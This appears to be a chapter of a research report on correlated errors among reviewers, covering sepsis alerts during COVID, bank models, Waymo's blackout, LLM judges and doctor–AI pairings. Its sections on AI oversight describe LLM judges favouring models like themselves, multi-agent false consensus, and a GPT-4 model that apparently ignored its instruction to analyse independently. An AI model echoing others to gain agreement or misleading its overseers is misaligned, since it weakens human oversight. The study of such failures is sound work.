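Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, which the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes as similar to the thresholds many hospitals use.

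| | Three weeks before the first COVID case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the increase occurred because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence could have raised the share only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest came from about 400 additional alerts a day.

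Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether those alerts were right. COVID patients were often very ill, and in the first wave more than a quarter needed a transfer to intensive care or died. But hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment.

Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID admission. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to a change in how often fever indicated a bacterial infection. For example, if 40 of 100 feverish patients have a bacterial infection, and a virus brings in another 100 feverish patients of whom only four have one, the share with a bacterial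 infection falls from 40% to 22%.

Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts "spurious", a stronger claim than the alert counts support. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote both papers, chaired the committee that switched the model off, so the papers are partly the decision-makers' own account. Switching it off still seems reasonable, because nurses had more alerts to deal with at a very bad time.

This was what engineers call a common cause, because many hospitals used the same model and the same disease changed their patients within weeks. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more. Earlier reviewers could not have tested the model on a disease that didn't exist yet, but they could have tested it in a bad flu season.

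A lack of monitoring is a serious alternative explanation for any harm, but it doesn't explain the rise in alerts. Alerts are easy to count, and the counts had clearly changed within two or three weeks, so a hospital that watched them could have acted as Michigan did. Neither paper gives evidence that incentives mattered.

Because the nurses had to respond to every alert, they detected a problem that earlier checks couldn't. Their complaints are a good way to detect a model that alerts too often, but they would be a poor way to detect one that COVID had caused to stop alerting, because missing alerts wouldn't annoy anyone on the ward.

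Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians and an AI committee both look for changes in technology, patients and behaviour, using a checklist that includes new scanners, coding systems and treatments. The checklist also includes a case in which doctors recorded more sepsis when hospitals could earn more for treating it than for other conditions. A hospital that scores its sepsis alert against diagnosis codes could then see the alert's detection rate shift even if neither the patients nor the model had changed.

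### Banks' machine learning in 2020

The pandemic also affected banks' models. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held about 88% of British bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said their machine-learning models had performed worse (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*).

When the economy changes, the mix of applicants may change, which a bank can detect with a measure such as the population stability index. The index won't detect concept drift, in which applicants with the same data become more or less likely to repay. A restaurant manager with a steady income might have been a safe borrower in 2019 and a risky one in 2020, with the same entries on the application form. The bank's developers and validators would both have learned from loans made before the change.

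Bholat and colleagues think sharp movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance (lenders letting borrowers postpone payments) forced banks to recalibrate their models, including traditional ones. Forbearance can also disrupt the reference standard. If a bank doesn't count a borrower in forbearance as in default, a model that predicted no default will look right while the forbearance lasts.

The survey is weak evidence about shared blind spots. The banks judged their own models, so a bank that hadn't noticed a problem would have reported none. The survey also didn't measure how much worse the models became, or whether different banks' models erred in the same direction.

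Government support made the pandemic a less severe test of banks' credit models than it might have been. Small businesses made more than 1.6 million applications for Bounce Back Loans. The state guaranteed these loans in full, and lenders didn't assess applicants' creditworthiness, so a bank's credit model could be badly wrong about those businesses without affecting who got one of these loans.

The Bank of England's follow-up, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), called for more continuous monitoring and validation in place of static tests. This would have helped banks notice problems sooner, although even continuous monitoring has to wait for borrowers to default. The survey gives no reason to think shared blind spots explain the problems better than missing monitoring does. It didn't cover what validators had expected or what their incentives were.

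Smaller banks reported using more outside models and data because of the pandemic, and sharing suppliers could make the next shock worse. Relying on one supplier's model would be like changing the two-state model so that each reviewer still misses 60% of faults in changed conditions, but they all miss the same ones.

### Driverless taxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply.

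Waymo (2025) had announced in November that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The audits took several months and compared both programmes with industry standards and best practice, according to a company statement quoted by CleanTechnica (2025). EVMagz reports that the remote assistance matched guidelines from AVSC, an industry consortium. A year earlier, Waymo (2024) had announced that TÜV SÜD had also reviewed its work with police and fire crews.

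According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

In a hypothetical example of such a backlog, ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day with 5 requests a minute, nearly every car gets an answer at once. If a blackout raises this to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next request will take ten minutes to reach a worker. Each worker is as good as before, but the delay grows because all the cars depend on the same few people.

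Waymo (2026) gave figures to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides who may carry paying passengers in driverless cars. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car was recorded as needing help, and in over 96% of those the car then drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

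The consequences were serious in a few cases. The SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times and that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the hotline delays as well. A single power cut had therefore overwhelmed both remote assistance and the hotline, two programmes that TÜV SÜD had reviewed.

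An audit against a guideline will find this kind of problem only if the guideline covers how many requests the staff can handle at once, or if a curious auditor asks. A review of how workers handle individual requests would have found nothing wrong.

Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, offered a rival explanation, telling Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the software. The timeline supports this. Waymo had detected dark traffic signals by noon and began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its facilities had lost power. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that the mayor had texted Waymo's chief at 5.46 about a car blocking a fire truck, so it is hard to tell whether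 the company's own monitoring or the city's complaint led to the suspension.

Waymo added automatic alerts for a sudden rise in such requests only after the outage, which is strong evidence that monitoring had been inadequate. The basic fault was already known. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had recorded dozens of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly before the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Missing monitoring and too few remote staff probably explain more of the damage than a shared blind spot. The company and its reviewers may, however, have shared the assumption that cars would rarely all need help at once.

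The effect of incentives is harder to judge. Waymo has to pay its remote workers, and it loses fares when it suspends the service. At a city hearing in March 2026, it declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't tell whether it had economised on these workers.

Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its own cars completed every ride that day. Tesla competes with Waymo, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the claim is plausible. Each car had a human driver using driver-assistance software, so none had to wait for a remote worker.

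Waymo's other main remedy is to tell its cars when a whole area has lost power, so that they request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The change is worthwhile if the remote workers were nearly always approving the car's plan, but less so if they were catching mistakes. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the workers overruled the car.

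In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could also block roads and damage the phone networks that connect the cars to remote staff, so a fix designed for blackouts might not be enough.

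The CPUC questioned Waymo and other parties in January 2026, and the SFMTA (2026), the city's transport agency, replied in February on behalf of the emergency services. CPUC staff approved Waymo's updated safety plan on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal in its wider review of the rules for driverless passenger services, followed on 4 September. Waymo had told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the review needed to address. That claim is hard to accept after a 40-minute ambulance delay, particularly in a city that expects earthquakes.

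## How far do reviewers' errors overlap when measured?

Most measurements of overlap come from AI models answering questions with known answers, because researchers can run hundreds of models on thousands of questions fairly cheaply. There is less evidence on doctors working with models, and very little on auditors.

The studies also measure overlap in different ways. Suppose two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, and each model gets 30 wrong. Both models are wrong on 15 of the questions, and on 9 of those they choose the same wrong option.

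- The joint error rate is 15%. It would be 9% if their errors were independent.
- The error correlation, ρ, is (0.15 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21, or about 0.29.
- The rate of agreement when both are wrong is 9 out of 15, or 60%.

The joint error rate matters most to an auditor looking for faults, because a fault gets through whenever both reviewers miss it. How often the reviewers agree when both are wrong matters more to people who take matching answers as a sign of correctness.

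### Pairs of AI models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured agreement when both are wrong, using the answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
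| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models' measured errors can easily overlap more than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. But those explanations don't easily account for the most extreme pairs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

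Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, counts only the agreement beyond that:

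CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The two models in the example above are both right on 55 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9, so they agree on 64%. Two independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3, or 52%. CAPA is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.48, or 0.25. (The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

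Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. They considered whether harder questions could explain this, but similarity was only slightly higher on those questions.

This overlap distorts the results when one model marks another's work, because a judge that would make the same mistake marks a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason. The judges also underrated stronger models, because they didn't credit correct answers to questions they would have got wrong. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41%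 and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in Goel and colleagues' study gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

Overlapping errors can also affect people whom many organisations assess. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared mistakes probably don't account for the whole 20%. But the result suggests that a freelancer whom one bank's model wrongly refuses may not fare much better at a bank with a different model.

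### The panel of nine judges

The figure of 2.18 effective reviewers for a panel of nine comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges were models from seven families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their majority answer was the reference standard.

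The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% by voting. On two similar sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the loss.

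All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. A hospital that approved a report whenever nine models agreed would have a much weaker check than it might think.

Knowing which company made each judge was little help in predicting which judges would err together. The three most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). On average, pairs from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than pairs from different families. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families provided the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel did. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering increased the overlap slightly.

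Ambiguous sentences don't explain most of the overlap. The study deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

The study also concludes that shared difficulty explains little of the panel's shortfall. That conclusion is less convincing, because the study measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a sentence can be easy for people but hard for every model. Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which some inputs are harder for every reviewer in the pool, could still account for much of the correlation.

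Panels of people did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. That comparison favours people, because the researchers drew the panels from the same 100 answers that determined the correct answer. If most people had misread a sentence, their misreading would have counted as correct.

### False agreement and the consistency floor

All these measurements need an answer key, which a hospital or bank doesn't have for new cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked for a way to detect some shared errors without one. They define the false agreement rate as the share of false claims that two reviewers both accept. This is the same as the joint miss rate, so the same formula applies.

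The study tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from five families. The five datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, yes-or-no questions about a text, pairs of sentences, and film reviews. The study made 498 comparisons, each between two models on one dataset.

The researchers took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They trained two kinds of probe, mass-mean and logistic, on claims with known answers.

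Their check without an answer key uses pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true. For example, one claim might be that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, which is clear without doing the arithmetic. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The fraction of pairs of claims on which this happens is the consistency floor, a minimum for the rate of false agreement.

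Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and in the other 4, both reject it. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the consistency floor is 6%. Anyone can find the 6 by looking for contradictions. The other 4 look like correct answers because both models accept one claim and reject its opposite.

No other analysis of the same answers could raise the minimum for false agreement. When both models accept claim A and reject claim B in a pair, they are both right if A is true and both wrong if B is true. Their answers are the same in either case, so only outside information about the claims can show whether the models are right. For the same reason, the check can't give a useful maximum for false agreement.

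The share of false agreement that the floor catches depends heavily on the reviewers. For the models' own answers, it was between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Much of this was because the models said yes too readily, and after the researchers corrected for that, the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers, and a reviewer that never contradicts itself can still be wrong.

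After the same correction, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false on the sentence pairs, reading questions and film reviews. The floor, the minimum share that could be certified as false, was 2% to 11%.

A bank could use the check on two models that read loan files. It would ask each model whether the applicant's income covers the repayments, and separately whether it falls short. A person would review the files on which both models answered yes to both questions. A floor of zero wouldn't rule out shared errors, because two models that consistently misread freelancers' accounts would produce no contradictions. The bank would also need to choose claims that can't both be true. An applicant can be both employed and self-employed, so a model that accepts both claims hasn't necessarily made an error.

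### Why a different model family helped so little

People often try to avoid shared errors by choosing a second model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with the probes:

| | Two models from the same family | Two models from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
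| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing across families clearly lowered the correlation, but false agreement barely moved, and with logistic probes it went slightly the wrong way.

The formula for joint misses helps to explain this. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, with ρ = 0.36. Together they both accept 9.8% of false claims (0.2² + 0.36 × 0.16). Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, lowers that rate to 8.2%. But if the replacement accepts 26% of false claims, the rate returns to 9.8%. If the two original models each accepted only 15%, the rate would fall to 6.8% with no change in ρ.

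Two of the five model families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in pairs from different families, which made such pairs look worse. With those two models excluded, both kinds of pair were about equally accurate, but the gain from pairing different families was still only 0.9 percentage points with mass-mean probes and zero with logistic probes. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which pair was chosen mattered much more than whether its models came from the same family.

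Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own answers. False agreement was 9.1% with mass-mean probes and 13.3% with answers, after the correction for saying yes too readily. The part of the formula that depends only on error rates fell from 9.3% of false claims with answers to 5.4% with probes, while the part due to correlation hardly changed (4.0% to 3.7%). The comparison slightly favours the probes, since only they were trained on labelled claims.

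Accuracy doesn't always matter more than correlation. If two reviewers each miss only 2% of faults, they would both miss 0.04% if their errors were independent. With ρ = 0.36, they both miss 0.75%, nearly all of it because of the correlation. Lowering ρ to 0.26 would remove about a quarter of these joint misses, compared with a sixth when each reviewer misses 20%. Hospitals and railways that already have good reviewers should therefore care more about correlation than these results suggest.

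Gorbett and colleagues also tried to predict which agreed claims were false. The best method without extra labels was to recheck the claims on which the probes were least certain. With mass-mean probes, 23% of the tenth of agreed claims on which the probes were least certain were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. A detector trained on examples of false agreement did better than this method on the dataset it was trained on, but worse on new datasets. Using both models' internal activity was no better than using only the better model's.

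The models in this study gave one-word verdicts without step-by-step reasoning. Errors might overlap more or less among reviewers that reason at length or that check another model's writing.

### Doctors and AI models

Doctors and language models learn in very different ways, so their errors might overlap less than those of two models. The largest comparison, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It used 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, along with 40,762 answers from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each gave their five most likely diagnoses for the same cases.

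The models left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed, usually ranking it first. Groups of five physicians named it in 55% to 65% of those cases. When both were wrong, two models were more likely than a model and a physician to rank the same wrong diagnosis first. Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, even though most of the models were better than the average physician.

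But the physicians' and models' misses were correlated. The best model missed 34% of the cases and the average physician missed 49%, so if their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 17%. The study's percentages imply that both missed about 24%, which corresponds to a correlation (ρ) of roughly 0.3.

The advantage of combining doctors and models also came partly from voting. If a doctor and a model make different mistakes, their wrong diagnoses get one vote each, while correct ones accumulate votes. Voting doesn't help two auditors who miss the same fault, even if they miss it for different reasons.

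Newer models may leave fewer errors for doctors to catch. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with groups of intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases. A group counted as right if more than half of its diagnoses were correct.

| Who was right | Before physicians saw the model's help | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups and the model | 16 | 27 |
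| Senior physicians and the model | 7 | 5 |
| The model only | 13 | 4 |
| Senior physicians only | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody | 4 | 3 |

Without the model's help, neither group of physicians solved any case that the model had missed. Its help greatly reduced the physicians' separate errors but barely reduced the shared ones. The senior group missed 17 cases without help, including 4 that everyone missed, and 7 with help, including 3 that everyone missed. Littlewood warned of this pattern, in which reviewers improve and common failures make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Forty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and a model's broad training should help most with rare diseases.

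Results for mammograms are more mixed. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 women with breast cancer. Two radiologists had reported each woman's previous mammogram as normal. Specialists re-examined those images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and should have led to further tests. One AI model detected 83% of these missed cancers and 90% of the others, and a second detected 80% and 87%. The models therefore failed to detect the missed cancers about 1.6 times as often as the others. They also did worse on cancers whose position the radiologists disagreed about.

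Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding AI could catch more than 80% of the cancers that two radiologists overlook, but that is probably too optimistic. The models also detected nearly 90% of the cancers that specialists could not see on the earlier images even when they knew the diagnosis. This is hard to explain unless the models were given the later images, on which radiologists had already found the cancer. The results are more useful as evidence that the same cancers are hard for radiologists and models to detect than as an estimate of how many a model would have caught in time.

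### When one reviewer sees the other's answer

The studies so far mostly compared reviewers who worked separately. In daily use, a doctor often sees the model's answer or the model receives the doctor's, which can make their judgments much less independent.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors wrote down their own diagnoses, then pasted them into the model with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested it did not.

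*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) reports a follow-up analysis of 58 cases from the trial. The model's list contained every one of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. A doctor who saw all their diagnoses on the model's list might reasonably feel reassured, although the model had partly repeated what the doctor had told it.

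The researchers decided on this analysis only after seeing the transcripts, and it doesn't show how many of the repeated diagnoses were wrong. Overall, the doctors still did better with the model, scoring 82% when it answered second and 85% when it answered first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference sources. The difference between the two AI groups could have been chance. A second opinion can therefore be useful even if it isn't independent, but its agreement with the first is then weak evidence that either is right.

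Doctors can also follow a model's wrong advice. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when they received wrong recommendations from a language model, even though they had completed 20 hours of training in using AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment that found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

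These results show how a reviewer can lose independence by seeing another's answer first. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of images, and a radiologist working alone would misread 18% of those. Both would then be wrong on 1.8% of all images. If the same radiologist sees the model's answer first and misreads 54% of the images it gets wrong, as the most experienced readers did, both are wrong on 5.4%. A study that tested the radiologist and the model separately would give the 1.8% figure, a third of the actual rate in a hospital that shows the model's answer first.

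The size of the effect in ordinary practice is uncertain, because the experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also offers some evidence against the effect. In its trial in real clinics, physicians' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had helped to prepare the consultation. The researchers took this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. That is encouraging, but the comparison covered all the notes together. It could easily have missed physicians following the chatbot in the few cases where it was wrong, which are the ones that matter for safety.

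AI models can influence each other in the same way. Some developers build medical systems in which several language models play specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) used an AI auditor to check the discussions in 14,400 cases, across six such designs, for ten kinds of failure.

In 98% of cases, at least one model repeated its first view during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence, though this isn't a fault when the first view was correct. In 29%, the final answer gave weight to a model's assigned role, such as "senior specialist", instead of the evidence. In about 5%, a wrong consensus overrode a minority that had the right answer, so the system lost the benefit of an independent reviewer that had caught the mistake.

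Discussion also did not reliably improve accuracy. Many of the systems scored lower than a single model when that model was already strong. The failure rates are approximate, because medical experts who checked 400 of the auditor's verdicts disagreed with 48 of the 200 in which it had reported a failure.

### From question sets to real audits

A value of ρ from one of these studies can't be used directly in a calculation about a hospital or a bank, because it depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reviewers. Suppose Zöller and colleagues had added another 2,133 cases that were so easy that nobody got them wrong. The best model's miss rate would have halved from 34% to 17%, the physicians' from 49% to 24.5%, and the rate at which both missed from 24% to 12%. But ρ would have risen from about 0.3 to nearly 0.5, even though the physicians and the model were the same.

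The share of one reviewer's misses that the other catches would have stayed at about 30%, because the easy cases add no misses. This share is therefore safer to apply to a different mix of cases, although it too changes if the hard cases are of a different kind. The platform's editors chose cases partly for their teaching value, so very common and very difficult cases may both be under-represented. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement they measured as an upper limit on what a clinic could expect.

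Every model in these studies had to answer the same questions, but an auditor must first decide what to ask. None of the reviewers of the hospital's sepsis alert, for example, asked whether the discharge codes were reliable. Measurements on fixed questions leave out this kind of shared omission, so they could underestimate the overlap between auditors. They could also overestimate it, because two auditors may examine different parts of a system.

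Ghanem and Al-Bander base their estimates for AI auditors on the correlation among the nine judges. With so little direct evidence, that is a reasonable starting point, as long as it isn't treated as a measurement of audits.

Many of the AI models in these studies are now old. The upward trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found suggests that current models' errors are more alike. But newer models also make fewer errors, and how often models miss the same fault depends on both the similarity and the number of their errors. New measurements are needed to know which effect is larger.

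Amoei and colleagues know of no published study that compares the errors of unaided doctors with those of a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases, and they propose that hospitals run this comparison as an audit before adopting a model. None of the studies described here measured how often a bank's developers and validators overlook the same fault in a credit model, or how often two safety assessors accept the same weak claim about a train.

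## Does it matter who appoints and pays the auditor?

An auditor's report can omit a fault because the auditor didn't see it or because the auditor saw it and kept quiet. Both count as misses, and someone who has only the report can't tell which happened. Auditors often risk losing a client by reporting a fault, but nobody in the studies of doctors and AI models faced that risk, so those studies measured failures to see.

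Suppose a company hires three auditors to examine a program with 100 faults. Each auditor sees 90% of the faults, and they overlook faults independently of one another. But 20 of the faults would be so expensive to fix that the company would never rehire an auditor who reported them, and all three leave those out for that reason. Each report then omits 28 faults on average (the 20 expensive ones and a tenth of the other 80). Any two reports share about 21 omissions, compared with 8 if the omissions were independent, and the error correlation is 0.64.

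A fourth auditor with different training or a different method wouldn't help if hired on the same terms, because that auditor would have the same reason to keep quiet. The company's customers might ask for one because, from outside, the unreported faults look like a large shared blind spot. An equally skilled auditor whom the company couldn't drop would report about 18 of the 20.

The auditors' working notes would show which problem it was, but outsiders rarely see them. Another way to find out is to change who pays the auditors and see whether their reports change.

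### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its water and air, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

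Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
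- **Payment.** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

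Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old rules. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions and would not have clustered readings just under the limit. A regulator reading only the reports would have seen many separate auditors agreeing that the plants complied.

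Under the new rules, false readings of this kind fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time (nine in the first year and fifteen in the second), and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's audits under one set of rules with its audits under the other. A firm has the same ability to measure sulphur dioxide whether or not the plant pays it directly, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

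Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants had cut the most. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

### Which part of the package worked?

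The experiment shows that the whole package made reports more truthful and lowered pollution, but not which parts were responsible, because the researchers introduced them together. It therefore doesn't show that paying auditors through a neutral party is enough. The flat fee was nearly twice what other plants said they paid, so some auditors may have improved partly because they could now afford to take the samples. Only the accuracy pay came later, and the evidence that it helped is not experimental.

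Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor fairly safely. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. If the fee didn't cover sampling, auditors would skip it. The reasoning is convincing, but the experiment didn't test it.

Back-checks also work better on auditors with many clients. If an auditor falsifies results at ten plants and each plant has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the auditor falsifies results at only two plants, the chance is 36%.

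### How far does the result carry over to AI?

The conflict of interest is much the same when a medical device maker chooses and pays its notified body. A regulator could copy the Gujarat scheme by assigning notified bodies at random, paying them from a levy on manufacturers, and having another laboratory repeat a fifth of their tests.

Changing who appoints and pays AI auditors would probably help less than it did in Gujarat. Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable, but there is no comparable evidence that notified bodies falsify results. The plants also cut pollution because they expected penalties. An American bank that ignores its regulators' model guidance faces no criticism for that alone, so an honest validation report might change less. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

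A more basic difference is that the back-checkers in Gujarat could measure the right answer. In the hypothetical sepsis case, a back-checker who used the hospital's discharge codes would confirm the auditor's inflated 90% detection rate. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward those who used the codes and penalise a doctor who had reread the patients' notes and reported 72%. A scheme that stops auditors from keeping quiet about faults could make them more likely to miss the same ones, unless the back-checks use a better reference standard than the audits do.

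### Who can dismiss the auditor?

| Arrangement | Examples | Who can replace the auditor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays an outside auditor | European notified bodies; credit rating agencies | The company | Leniency brings in business |
| The company employs the auditor | Internal audit at banks | The company's management or board | The auditor's career depends on the company |
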